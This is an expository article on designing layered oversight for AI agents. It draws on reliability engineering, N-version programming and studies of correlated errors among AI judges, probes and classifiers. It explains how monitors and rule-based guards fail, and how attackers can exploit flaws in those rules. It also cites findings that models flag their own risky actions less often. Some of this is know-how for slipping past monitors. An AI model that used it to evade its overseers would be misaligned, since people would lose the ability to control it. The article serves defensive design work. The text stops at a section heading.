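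The Sizewell B power station in England has two very different channels. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) describes the primary system as about 100,000 lines of software, which also tests its own hardware and manages its backup parts. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that so much code contained no mistakes. It was required to fail on no more than one demand in 1,000.

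The secondary system is hard-wired and needs no software. It does much less than the primary system, but its design is simple enough that engineers might be able to show it has no faults at all. For that reason, the primary system cannot overrule a shutdown by the secondary.

### Multiplying two small numbers

Multiplying the channels' failure rates underestimates how often such a pair fails together if some demands are harder than others for both channels. Suppose 1% of demands are difficult, and each channel fails on a tenth of those and on none of the rest. Each channel then fails on one demand in 1,000 overall, and multiplying the two rates gives a joint failure rate of one in a million. But even if the channels' failures on difficult demands are independent, they fail together on 1% × 10% × 10% of all demands, or one in 10,000, which is a hundred times higher.

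Littlewood and Rushby avoid this problem by asking a different question about each channel. For the complex channel, A, they ask how likely it is to fail on a given demand. For the simple channel, B, they ask how likely it is to be imperfect, meaning that it would fail on at least one demand. A channel that is perfect in this sense may still lack useful functions, but it never fails to shut the reactor down when it should.

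There are then four possibilities on any demand:

| | B is perfect | B is imperfect |
|---|---|---|
| **A works** | Safe | Safe |
| **A fails** | Safe | Possibly unsafe |

Only the last combination can cause the system to fail. B might still work on that particular demand, but Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst, which is that an imperfect B fails whenever A does. The chance of failure is then at most the chance of that combination:

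chance that the system fails on a demand ≤ chance that A fails × chance that B is imperfect

Multiplying is valid here because B was already either perfect or faulty before the demand arrived. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017) illustrate this with two urns in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*. One holds every demand the plant could face, with black balls for those on which A fails. The other holds every version of B that its developers might have produced, with black balls for the faulty ones. Drawing a ball from one urn does not affect the colour of the ball drawn from the other.

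If A fails on one demand in 1,000 and there is a 1 in 100 chance that B is imperfect, the bound on the system's chance of failure is 1 in 100,000. That figure averages two cases. There is a 99% chance that B is perfect and the system never fails, and a 1% chance that B is imperfect and the system may be no better than A alone, failing on one demand in 1,000.

The argument requires B to be better than A only at being free of faults. A channel known to fail, even rarely, does not improve the bound. If engineers knew that B failed on one demand in 100, the bound would be A's own failure rate of 1 in 1,000.

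### What the bound leaves out

An assessor has only beliefs about the two probabilities, and those beliefs may be linked. Someone who sees A fail in testing may wonder whether the engineers misunderstood what both channels were meant to do. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a separate allowance for causes of failure that the channels share. British nuclear guidance recommends a limit of 1 in 100,000. Using that figure as the allowance doubles the chance of failure in the worked example to about 2 in 100,000.

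As the channels improve, this allowance soon makes up most of the total. If the chances of A failing and of B being imperfect were both 1 in 10,000, their product would be 1 in 100 million, but the allowance would keep the total at about 1 in 100,000. At that point, checking that both channels have the right instructions and sensors is more useful than improving either one.

The chance that B is perfect is also hard to establish. Zhao and colleagues point out that tests alone may not be enough, because a channel with a very rare fault could also produce a long run of successes. Formal proof, which shows mathematically that a program meets its specification, provides stronger evidence, though the specification may be wrong. Zhao and colleagues also relax the requirement from perfect to "quasi-perfect", meaning a failure rate below some tiny limit. If that limit is one failure per million demands,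 the bound in the worked example rises only from 10 in a million to about 11.

Popov found a problem with Littlewood and Rushby's worst-case assumption that an imperfect B fails whenever A does. Suppose an assessor keeps this assumption while learning from tests, and A fails once while B works. An imperfect B would have failed too, so the assessor must conclude that B is perfect and the whole system can never fail. Popov calls it "clearly implausible" that a failure of A could prove this. He does not think the difficulty is inherent in reasoning about perfection. The assumption gives a cautious bound before testing, but it is not a sensible way to interpret the test results.

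### The price of needless shutdowns

The calculation so far covers only misses. Littlewood and Rushby treat uncommanded activation, a shutdown when nothing is wrong, as a second type of failure. Adding a second channel reduces misses but makes needless shutdowns more likely, because either channel can trigger a shutdown by itself.

They assess the risk as a sum of three parts:

- the cost of a missed emergency × how often emergencies occur × the chance that the system fails
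- the cost of a needless shutdown by A × how often A causes one
- the cost of a needless shutdown by B × how often B causes one

Because emergencies are rare, the simple channel can prevent only a few missed emergencies, but it can cause a needless shutdown on any day. Suppose a reactor has one emergency a year, and adding the simple channel reduces the expected number of missed emergencies from 0.001 a year to 0.00002. If the channel also causes one needless shutdown every ten years, it is worth having only if a missed emergency is more than about 100 times as bad as a needless shutdown. This is easy to accept for a reactor, but the choice is harder for other plants, such as chemical plants, where stopping and restarting are among the most dangerous operations.

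A channel can catch every emergency and still shut the reactor down needlessly, as one that kept it permanently off would. Littlewood and Rushby therefore give B a separate chance of being imperfect at avoiding needless shutdowns, and engineers need separate evidence to estimate it.

Shutting down also has to be safe. Littlewood and Rushby regard one-out-of-two systems as most appropriate where there is a safe state, one the system can enter and stay in without danger. A reactor usually has such a state, but an aircraft in flight can't just stop.

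### Aircraft, which cannot stop

Aircraft designers can instead use a "monitored architecture", in which one channel does all the work and a much simpler monitor checks for violations of a safety requirement. If the monitor raises an alarm, other systems ignore the channel's output and a backup, such as another computer or the pilots, takes over.

By the same reasoning, the rate of undetected failures is at most the working channel's failure rate times the chance that the monitor is imperfect, plus an allowance for parts the two share, such as sensors. A 1 in 1,000 chance of imperfection would already reduce the risk considerably. But all needless alarms come from the monitor. If these alarms have serious consequences, Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the chance of an imperfection that causes them may have to be as low as one in a million, although good test results could relax the figure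 to around 1 in 1,000.

American Airlines Flight 903 showed how serious a needless alarm can be. In May 1997, the Airbus A300 went into a series of stalls and rolled faster than 40 degrees per second. A monitor that checked for faulty data classified any roll that fast as physically implausible, so it triggered a reset as if there were an electronic fault. The pilots' instrument displays went blank while they were trying to recover. The monitor had worked as specified. Its designers' mistake was to treat a fast roll as proof of bad data, and checking the monitor against its specification would not have found that mistake.

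Designers can prevent needless alarms by letting another component veto them, but this has its own dangers. In February 2005, an Airbus A340 was flying from Hong Kong to London when one engine lost power and another began to fail. According to *Aircraft Accident Report 4/2007*, by Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch, the tanks feeding those engines had run dry because the aircraft had stopped transferring fuel from its other tanks. The crew diverted to Amsterdam and landed safely on three engines.

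A simple device had been measuring the fuel independently and could have warned the crew, but the warning computer disregarded its signal because at least one of the two main fuel computers still appeared to be functioning. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that this design may have been meant to avoid false alarms, since the main computers had more sensor data and could judge fuel levels more accurately. The more capable overseer could thus override the simpler one even after partly failing. According to the CAA, Britain's aviation regulator, the investigators recommended that Airbus review the logic so that the simple device's low-fuel signal always triggers a warning.

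Littlewood and Rushby would also change what the monitor measures. A check on how fuel is distributed among the tanks could have raised the alarm much earlier in the flight, probably with few false alarms. Choosing a better quantity to check can reduce both missed problems and false alarms, which changing the voting rule for two overseers usually cannot do.

### Which AI overseers have earned a veto

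An AI agent often has a safe state, because a command that does not run cannot do damage. Sistla and colleagues' system strengthens this protection by running each command in a disposable copy of the file system and holding back network requests. It keeps the results only if the rules permit everything the command did. Otherwise, the real files stay as they were.

Some tasks have no safe stopping point. If an agent is halfway through moving a customer database to a new server, blocking the next command could leave both copies unusable. Pausing an agent while it repairs a hospital's booking system may also do harm. The designer could apply the veto before the first irreversible step, or arrange for someone to take over after a block, as a pilot does when the autopilot disconnects.

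An overseer with a veto must also be one that somebody can verify. A fixed rule such as "never delete the backup folder" might qualify. It has a precise meaning, and engineers can examine how the system recognises the folder and every kind of deletion. The rule also gives the same result however persuasive the agent or user is. In one task from Reddy and colleagues, the user gave false information to obtain a cancellation that the airline's policy forbade. With fixed rules that checked the booking database, the agent handled the task correctly in all 16 runs. Without them, it succeeded in at most one run.

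Suppose a reasoning model misses 5% of attempts to delete the backup folder, and there is a 1% chance that the fixed rule contains a flaw. The bound is then one successful deletion in 2,000 attempts, before any allowance for shared causes. But Littlewood and Rushby assume that the rule's flaws do not influence which attempts arrive. An attacker who discovers a flaw will exploit it, and may choose the attempts that the reasoning model is also most likely to miss. In the worst case, the reasoning model misses all of these, and the only protection left is the 99% chance that the rule has no flaw.

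A simple, fixed rule can still be wrong, as the airline's baggage rule showed. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which describes another rule-based system for agents, warns that a wrong rule or a missing exception still produces wrong decisions. The risk grows when an AI model writes the rules. *NOMOS* (2026) treats such rules as untrusted until a separate program has checked them. Without one of its checks, faulty rules let an attack succeed in 2.1% to 14.3% of test pairs, depending on the set of tasks.

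Sistla and colleagues' results show how far verification can currently go. Their system blocked all 344 attacks that it could model, while Claude Code's auto mode caught 91.6% of them. It also wrongly blocked 4.7% of harmless runs, compared with 9.7% for auto mode. However, their proofs cover the rules but not the component that works out what a command has done. Testing exposed gaps in that component, and 40% of simulated attacks succeeded against early versions. None succeeded after repairs, which is encouraging but doesn't prove that the component is correct.

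The system also makes a mistake much like the one on Flight 903. When an agent searches every file on a computer for a word, the search opens files marked secret. The system then treats the agent as having read the secrets and blocks later actions, even if the agent never uses the files' contents. This caused 17 of the system's 74 false alarms. Because real attacks are rare, Sistla and colleagues expect most blocks in practice to hit harmless work. If 1% of runs were attacks and the system caught them all, a false-alarm rate of 4.7% would still mean more than four needless blocks for each correct one.

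How tolerable this is depends on the task. *NOMOS* found that a rule allowing agents to act only on targets the user has named interferes little with payments or password changes, because the user normally names the target. The rule was too restrictive to be practical for open-ended messaging, where the agent often has to read to find out whom to contact. Many harms also have no precise rule that would catch them. Sistla and colleagues estimate that between 22% and 28% of the agent runs they examined on two benchmarks require an overseer that understands content, for example to notice malicious code in a file the agent is allowed to edit.

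A learned classifier can judge content, but Littlewood and Rushby's argument does not justify giving it a veto. Nobody can write a complete specification of "harmful" for engineers to check it against, and its developers know that it makes mistakes. The chance that it is imperfect is therefore 1, so adding it does not improve the bound. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) gives similar advice for robots and vehicles. It allows machine learning in a sensor but not in the guards that decide whether the system has left its safe limits, because learning might make the guards' behaviour unverifiable.

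Even a probe, the learned overseer that takes the least compute, fails this test. It does little more than multiply and add, so engineers can verify its arithmetic completely. But they cannot verify that its score is high whenever a request is harmful, because that depends on what the guarded model's activations mean.

A learned classifier's measured errors may still justify giving it a veto, as the cheap overseer's did in the running example at cost ratios above 174. But that justification is only as reliable as the latest measurements.

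## Majority voting and errors that overseers share

A veto lets one mistaken overseer stop the work, while under majority voting no overseer can block a case unless others agree. But two overseers that disagree are tied, so a third vote is needed. According to an old saying, navigators should take one chronometer to sea or three, but never two, because if two clocks disagree nobody can tell which is wrong.

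The third vote could come from a person or another expensive model, but a second cheap overseer usually costs much less. The two cheap overseers can then outvote the expensive one. Whether their majority should win depends on how often each overseer is right and whether they tend to make the same mistakes.

### Two out of three

Engineers use majority voting to protect computers from faulty parts. In triple modular redundancy, three copies of a circuit compute the same result, and a simple circuit called a voter outputs whatever at least two of them produced. If each copy is right with probability *R* and the copies fail independently, the majority is right with probability 3*R*² − 2*R*³. For example, if each copy fails once in 100 times, the majority is wrong about three times in 10,000.

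With three overseers, the system blocks an action if at least two flag it. This can reduce both misses and false alarms, which none of the two-overseer rules did in the running example. Suppose the designer adds a second cheap overseer that, like the first, catches 90% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 8% of harmless ones, and that all three err independently. The majority then catches 98.1 of the 100 harmful actions and raises about 78 false alarms. The expensive overseer alone would catch 95 and raise 99.

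The mathematical case for larger panels goes back to the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If voters decide independently and each is right more than half the time, the majority's accuracy rises towards certainty as the panel grows. If each voter is right 70% of the time, a panel of three is right 78.4% of the time and a panel of nine 90.1%. Kohli (2026) summarises the theorem in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, then tests how well it fits AI judges.

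An overseer can be right about almost all actions and still fail the theorem's test of competence on the harmful ones. If 1% of actions are harmful, an overseer that catches only 40% of them and never raises a false alarm is right 99.4% of the time. But it is wrong about most harmful actions, so adding more voters like it makes the majority worse at catching them. A majority vote of three such overseers would catch 35% of harmful actions, and a vote of nine would catch only 27%. This probably explains why the majority of 14 lenient judges in *Beyond Consensus* caught so few invalid outputs. Designers therefore need to check competence separately on harmful and harmless cases.

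### When cheap votes outnumber a better one

A majority can be less accurate than its best member, and Condorcet's theorem does not guarantee otherwise. Suppose two cheap overseers are each right 70% of the time, an expensive one is right 90% of the time, and all three err independently. The majority is right 86.8% of the time, so the designer would do better to ignore the cheap overseers.

The majority differs from the expensive overseer only when both cheap ones vote against it. The table shows how often that happens in 1,000 cases.

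| Accuracy of each cheap overseer | Cheap pair rightly overrules | Cheap pair wrongly overrules | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 49 | 81 | 86.8% |
| 75% | 56 | 56 | 90.0% |
| 80% | 64 | 36 | 92.8% |

At 80%, the cheap pair corrects more of the expensive overseer's mistakes than it introduces, and the majority becomes the better judge.

The break-even point follows from the odds of being right. An expensive overseer that is right 90% of the time has odds of 9 to 1. A cheap overseer that is right 75% of the time has odds of 3 to 1, so two that agree have odds of 3 × 3 to 1, or 9 to 1. If the expensive overseer were right 99% of the time, each cheap one would have to be right about 91% of the time to justify an equal vote. Giving the more accurate overseer a heavier vote avoids this problem.

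If the second cheap overseer were an exact copy of the first, its agreement would add no evidence, but the pair would still have two votes out of three.

### Twenty-seven programs for the same job

In N-version programming, several teams separately write a program from the same specification, every program runs on every input, and the system uses the majority's output. Software engineers once hoped that programs written this way would fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

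Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program to decide, from radar data, whether to launch an interceptor at a possible missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with each other, and accepted a program only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran all the programs on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program.

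Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same test about 126 times, but this happened 1,255 times. On two of the tests, eight programs failed together.

The programmers worked separately but still made some of the same mistakes. In the researchers' preliminary analysis, every shared fault affected programs from both universities. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give the wrong answer in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Others overlooked one of the possible arrangements when checking whether three points lie on a straight line. Even the most experienced real-time programmer made several mistakes that others had also made. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be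 harder for everyone. They also cite an aircraft crash in which a single vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system.

Knight and Leveson cautioned that their result might not extend beyond this one application. They concluded only that voting may be less reliable than the assumption of independence predicts, not that it is useless. The experiment was nonetheless controversial among supporters of N-version programming. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of these supporters of describing it inaccurately.

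More testing cannot always settle such a dispute. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that when software must almost never fail, experiments cannot justify assuming that programs fail independently. For example, if two programs each fail once in a million runs, and their failures are independent, they would fail together once in a trillion runs, and nobody could run enough tests to check.

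*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the original experiment forty years later, with AI agents in place of the students. The agents used models from several companies and wrote in three programming languages, and 48 of their 69 programs passed the acceptance tests. Two or more of the 48 failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with about 115 expected if failures had been independent.

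Voting still helped. On average, a single program failed on 387 tests and a group of three with majority voting failed on 131. About two thirds of all possible groups never failed. But if the failures had been independent, the average group would have failed on fewer than one test in a million, so nearly all the failures that remained after voting came from shared mistakes.

Ron and colleagues trace many of these mistakes to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. AI overseers that all work from one written definition of harm could have the same problem, because even very different models may misread an unclear sentence in the same way.

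### Nine AI judges with about two votes between them

Kohli measured how much shared errors weaken a panel of AI judges. The panel had nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the main dataset, each judge read two sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already answered each of the 1,000 items, and Kohli treated their most common answer as correct. Kohli used two more datasets of the same size to test whether the results held elsewhere.

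For each pair of judges, Kohli calculated the correlation between their errors. A correlation of 0 means that two judges err together no more often than chance would predict, and 1 means that they err on exactly the same items. The average was 0.391. A formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of effective votes, meaning the number of independent judges that would supply as much information:

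effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

Here *k* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation. For nine judges, the formula gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 effective votes. The other two datasets gave 2.35 and 2.48. Adding judges would hardly help, because the result can never exceed 1/*r*. With the correlation Kohli found, that limit is less than 2.6, and five judges already provide almost two effective votes.

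The panel was right on 72.0% of the main dataset, and its best member alone was right on 71.8%. When Kohli simulated judges with the same individual error patterns but independent votes, their majority was right about 94% of the time. On the other two datasets, the panel did worse than its best member, with 77.7% against 84.2% and 88.7% against 91.2%. A designer would need some questions with known answers to identify the best member, but could then save the cost of the other eight.

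The most worrying result for oversight is that the nine judges were right on only 90.9% of the 319 items in the main dataset on which they all agreed. Unanimous verdicts from independent judges of the same quality would have been right more than 99.9% of the time. If several overseers all approve a harmful action, no disagreement prompts anyone to look at it again.

Unclear questions don't seem to fully explain the errors that the judges shared. 36 of the 51 items that all nine judges got wrong were among the third on which people disagreed most, but the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes on the items where at least 80% of people agreed. Differences in difficulty explained just 6.8% of the gap between the real panel and the simulated one. People seem to share fewer errors than these models do. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators would provide between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes,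 assuming that they are interchangeable.

More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed little of the gap. Kohli tried the Dawid–Skene method, which estimates each judge's error pattern from the votes alone, and tried weighting judges by their measured accuracy. Neither closed more than 11% of the gap on any dataset, even though the accuracy weights relied on correct answers that a deployed system would not have. Weights based on the correlations closed 20.6% of the gap on a dataset where judges chose the better of two responses, but they reduced accuracy from 88.7% to 86.2% on another.

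In theory, a rule that accounts for dependence between judges can do much better. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, describe situations in which every judge is better than chance, yet a weighted vote that assumes independence still gets a fixed share of cases wrong however many judges are added. A rule that models the dependence correctly approaches perfect accuracy in the same situations. Their method also beat standard methods on three real tasks. Kohli's mixed results suggest the gain depends on how well the designer can estimate the correlations.

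According to *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), which covers 67 models, no vote or cascade can pick the right verdict if every judge gave the wrong one. On Kohli's main dataset, all nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of items, so no method of choosing among their answers could have exceeded 94.9% accuracy. Pairwise correlations between models tend to underestimate how often all of them fail at once, so a designer should count those cases directly.

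In the running example, shared errors of this size would make the majority vote worse than the expensive overseer alone. If the two cheap overseers' errors had a correlation of 0.39, and the expensive one still erred independently of both, the majority would catch 94.9% of harmful actions and raise about 356 false alarms. The expensive overseer alone catches slightly more and raises only 99. The number of false alarms is especially sensitive to this correlation, and a value of just 0.03 would cancel the reduction that the third vote achieved.

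### Which overseers make the same mistakes

Using models from different companies seems to make overseers only slightly more independent. In Kohli's panel, the average correlation was about 0.44 between models from the same company and 0.39 between models from different ones. The most correlated pair, at 0.60, was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different companies.

Newer and stronger models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. All three erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more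 capable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that more accurate models share more errors, though a shared developer or architecture also mattered substantially.

Cheap and expensive models can complement each other. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of small ones whose weights anyone can download. Adding five small models to a panel of six leading ones doubled its effective votes, from 1.9 to 3.8, and raised the majority's accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%. Part of the gain in accuracy may have come from breaking ties, because the researchers counted ties as errors.

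Including the small models was not always worthwhile. They were right only 66% of the time on this dataset, and the three leading models from different companies reached 93.3% without them. On a second dataset, the leading models averaged 68% accuracy and the small ones 65%, and the mixed panel had the best result, at 71.3%. As in the 70/70/90 example, adding cheap overseers helps most when they are nearly as accurate as the expensive ones.

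Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, asked how often two models accept the same false claim. They show that this depends on each model's error rate and on the correlation between their errors. The same formula gives the share of harmful actions that two overseers both miss:

share both miss = *a* × *b* + *r* × √(*a*(1 − *a*) × *b*(1 − *b*))

Here *a* and *b* are the two miss rates and *r* is the correlation. With the running example's miss rates of 10% and 5%, a correlation of 0.3 raises this share from 0.5% to about 2.5%. The either-flag rule would then catch about 97.5% of harmful actions instead of 99.5%. Shared errors therefore weaken a veto as well as a majority vote.

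The formula also shows why using different kinds of overseers can do little to reduce shared errors. Across 15 models, Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families reduced the average error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 for one type of probe. But the share of false claims that both probes accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of probe it rose slightly. The correlation accounted for only about half of the shared errors. A designer who picks a less accurate overseer for the sake of variety may therefore increase shared errors.

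Reading models' internal activations did not make their errors more independent either. Probes on two models both accepted the same false claim less often than the models' written answers did, but only because the probes were more accurate, and their errors were at least as correlated. This is compatible with Anthropic's finding that a probe and a text classifier each caught things the other missed, since Gorbett and colleagues measured correlation between probes and between written answers, but not between a probe and a written answer.

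Some shared errors can be found without knowing the right answers. If two models each accept both "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the opposite claim, they must share at least one error. But this check misses errors that don't lead to contradictions, such as a falsehood that both models believe consistently.

If the model that proposed the action also casts the third vote, it may judge the action leniently. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Attribution Bias* that models report risky or incorrect actions less often when the action appears as their own earlier turn in a conversation. Simply telling a model that it had produced the action did not cause this leniency. A designer who must use the same model can therefore reduce the problem by presenting the action in a new conversation.

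Asking overseers to reason or confer before voting may not help. When Kohli's judges reasoned step by step, their errors became more correlated and the panel's effective number of votes fell to 1.94. In *SLMJURY*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) had small models critique each other's verdicts over several rounds, and accuracy fell in every arrangement they tested. Ordinary voting among their best judges, which were already right about 89% of the time, raised accuracy by only 0.06 percentage points.

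A designer can measure shared errors by running all the candidate overseers on the same cases with known answers. Hossain and colleagues also recommend using such cases to choose the voting rule. When they used 100 labelled examples to choose a rule for each of eight fact-checking datasets, their method selected an ordinary majority every time. Shared errors reduce the value of a majority vote, but a more elaborate rule is worth using only if it does better in tests.

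### When the majority erases a warning

Even when overseers make different mistakes, a majority can discard the one correct verdict. Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, studied this in fact-checking by having three AI judges read the evidence on a claim and vote on whether it supported the claim, refuted it, conflicted or was insufficient. For the claim that face masks cause hypoxia, the evidence included a general refutation for healthy people and a concern about prolonged use by people with lung disease. The dataset labels this evidence as conflicting, but the panel ruled the claim refuted, with an average confidence of 96%.

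The panel wrongly took a side on 28 of 150 claims with conflicting evidence. All three votes were available for 27 of these. The judges were unanimous in 14 of them, so a different way of counting the votes would not have helped. In the other 13, one judge declined to take a side and the other two outvoted it.

Xu also tried a rule under which a single vote for "conflicting" stopped the panel from taking a side. The panel then recognised 89.3% of the conflicts instead of 77.3%, but its accuracy on claims with one-sided evidence fell from 78% to 67%, because lone dissenters were sometimes wrong. The test had 150 conflicting claims and 100 one-sided ones, so the rule gained 18 correct verdicts and lost 11. Nobody has independently confirmed the dataset's "conflicting" labels, so both numbers depend on the original annotators' judgement.

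The trade-off looks much worse at a realistic base rate of conflicting claims, which were unusually common in Xu's test. In the part of the original dataset that supplied most of the other claims, 38 of 500 were conflicting and 427 were one-sided. If the panel performed equally well on those 500 claims, acting on every dissent would identify about 5 more conflicts but withhold about 47 correct verdicts. The rule would be worth using only if missing a conflict were about ten times as bad as withholding a correct verdict.

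## Weighting verdicts by confidence

In Xu's fact-checking test, a lone dissenting judge always lost under one rule and always won under the other, regardless of how likely the dissenter was to be right. A weighted vote gives a verdict more weight when it is stronger evidence, so one very reliable overseer can outvote two mediocre ones. The main difficulty is estimating how much weight each verdict should get.

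### What a vote is worth

Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, studied groups that must choose between two options, such as the three department heads who run a firm. If the members err independently and both options are equally likely to be right beforehand, each member's vote should have a weight of

log(*p* / (1 − *p*))

where *p* is the probability that the member is right. The group adds up the weights on each side, and the larger total wins. The fraction is the member's odds of being right. The weights below use base-10 logarithms, like the earlier examples.

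| Probability of being right | Odds of being right | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 60% | 1.5 to 1 | 0.18 |
| 70% | 2.3 to 1 | 0.37 |
| 80% | 4 to 1 | 0.60 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 0.95 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 2.00 |

An expensive overseer's verdict should prevail over that of two cheap ones whenever its weight is greater than their combined weight. In the earlier example, with accuracies of 70%, 70% and 90%, the expensive overseer wins by 0.95 to 0.74. If one of the cheap overseers improved to 80%, the pair should narrowly win, by 0.97 to 0.95.

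A member's weight depends only on that member's accuracy, but its influence also depends on the other members' accuracy. *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (Shapley and Grofman, 1984) gives the example of three people who are right 55%, 60% and 70% of the time. The most accurate person should decide alone, because that person's weight of 0.37 is more than the other two's combined weight of 0.26. If the least accurate person improves to 65%, that combined weight rises to 0.45, and a simple majority becomes the best rule.

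With three overseers and fixed weights, either one overseer outweighs the other two together and always decides, or none does and the majority always wins. The designer therefore needs only rough weights. Larger groups allow more varied rules. For five people with accuracies of 90%, 90%, 60%, 60% and 60%, Shapley and Grofman calculate that a simple majority is right 87.7% of the time and either of the two best members alone is right 90% of the time. The weighted vote is right 92.7% of the time. Under it, the two best members decide when they agree, and the other three break the tie when they don't.

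Harmful actions are rare, so before any overseer reviews an action, it is more likely to be safe than harmful. Shapley and Grofman note that the weights can stay the same in such cases. Only the total needed to block an action changes, as in Chair and Varshney's rule.

### Flags and passes from the same overseer

A single accuracy figure is too crude for most overseers because their flags and passes are rarely equally reliable. Thomopoulos and colleagues therefore give each detector two weights, one based on the likelihood ratio of its flag and the other on the likelihood ratio of its pass.

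Suppose a cautious filter flags nearly anything suspicious, while a reluctant classifier flags only blatant harm.

| | Harmful actions flagged | Harmless actions flagged | Weight of a flag | Weight of a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious filter | 99% | 20% | 0.69 | 1.90 |
| Reluctant classifier | 50% | 0.1% | 2.70 | 0.30 |

The filter's flags are weak evidence of harm, but its passes are strong evidence of safety. The classifier's flags are very strong evidence of harm, but its passes are almost no evidence of safety. If 1% of actions are harmful, the filter judges about 80% of all actions correctly. Weighting by that overall accuracy would give each of its verdicts a weight of 0.61, which is about right for its flags but less than a third of the weight its passes should have.

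### From verdicts to scores

Two flags from the same overseer can also differ in strength, but a bare verdict hides whether the case was borderline or obvious.

Thomopoulos and colleagues let each detector send one extra bit indicating whether its reading was far from the threshold. In their example, four identical detectors each catch 95% of targets with a 5% false-alarm rate. Combining only the verdicts catches 99.95% of targets with a 1.4% false-alarm rate. Adding the extra bit lowers the false-alarm rate to 0.13% and slightly raises the catch rate. Sending the complete readings would lower the false-alarm rate only a little further, to 0.1%.

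The extra bit helps so much because it separates strong flags from weak ones. By the paper's figures, a confident flag has a likelihood ratio of almost 40 and a hesitant one has a ratio of less than 2, while a flag of unknown confidence has a ratio of 19. The bit even helps a pair of identical detectors, which gain nothing from combining verdicts without it.

If an overseer can state its probability of being right, the designer can put that probability into the weight formula separately for each case. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* (Meyen, Sigg and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of three students judging a criminal suspect. One is 76% confident that the suspect is innocent, and the other two are each 51% confident of guilt. A majority vote would convict, but the weighted vote acquits with about 75% confidence.

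When only two overseers vote, this rule follows the more confident one. The overseer that prevails can therefore change from case to case, whereas the two-overseer rules examined earlier fix the response to each kind of disagreement in advance. For example, a cheap filter could prevail on a command it recognises, and a reasoning model on a command that takes some working out.

Meyen and colleagues tested the method on seven groups of three students, who judged from a rapid series of coloured disks whether a coin was biased. Weighting the students' individual answers by confidence was as accurate as letting the groups talk, and both were more accurate than a simple majority vote. But the researchers chose a task on which people's confidence was known to be reliable, and they kept the students' evidence independent by showing each one a different series. Designers of AI oversight can seldom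 ensure that overseers' confidence is reliable or that their evidence is independent.

### What the weights take for granted

The formula works only if the overseers are calibrated, meaning their stated confidence matches how often they are right. Errors near the top of the scale matter most. Raising stated confidence from 90% to 99% doubles the weight, and raising it to 99.9% triples it. At 100% the weight is infinite, so no number of other overseers could outvote that overseer. A designer can cap the weights to prevent this, but a cap doesn't make the confidence below it more accurate. *Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognition* warns that confidence can be so badly biased that a plain majority beats a weighted vote.

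Temperature scaling, a common way to correct miscalibrated confidence, divides every log-odds score by the same number. Dividing by two turns 99% confidence into about 91%. This can correct an overseer that is overconfident by a consistent amount, but not one that is overconfident about deletions and underconfident about passwords.

The scores must also be on comparable scales. If one overseer reports a probability and another a severity from 1 to 10, adding them makes no sense. Even two calibrated probabilities must be combined carefully, because both already include the base rate. Suppose 1% of actions are harmful and two independent overseers each report a 5% chance of harm. Each report is separate evidence that the action is riskier than usual, so the combined estimate should be higher than their 5% average. The correct estimate is about 22%, found by multiplying the two odds and dividing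 once by the prior odds.

A designer can put any kind of score on a common scale by running the overseers on labelled cases. If a score of 7 occurs 20 times as often on harmful cases as on harmless ones, its weight is the base-10 logarithm of 20, or 1.3. However, this requires many harmful examples, and Anthropic's set of 52 overreaching actions would provide only about five for each point on a ten-point scale.

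Conditions must then stay stable, because a new kind of attack or a new version of the overseer can change what a score means. *Adaptive decision fusion for unequiprobable sources* proposes updating the error rates from the combined verdict, using a method similar to the one described earlier. But an overseer with too much weight will largely determine the combined verdict, so its weight will appear justified.

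Finally, the formula assumes independent errors. Meyen and colleagues point out that radiologists who all read the same X-ray aren't independent, because a poor image can mislead all of them. Several AI overseers reading the same incomplete log could be misled in the same way. Shapley and Grofman suggest sorting voters into blocs whose members tend to err together and treating each bloc as one voter. Verdicts from two prompts to the same model, for example, would share a single weight.

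### When the confident overseer is wrong

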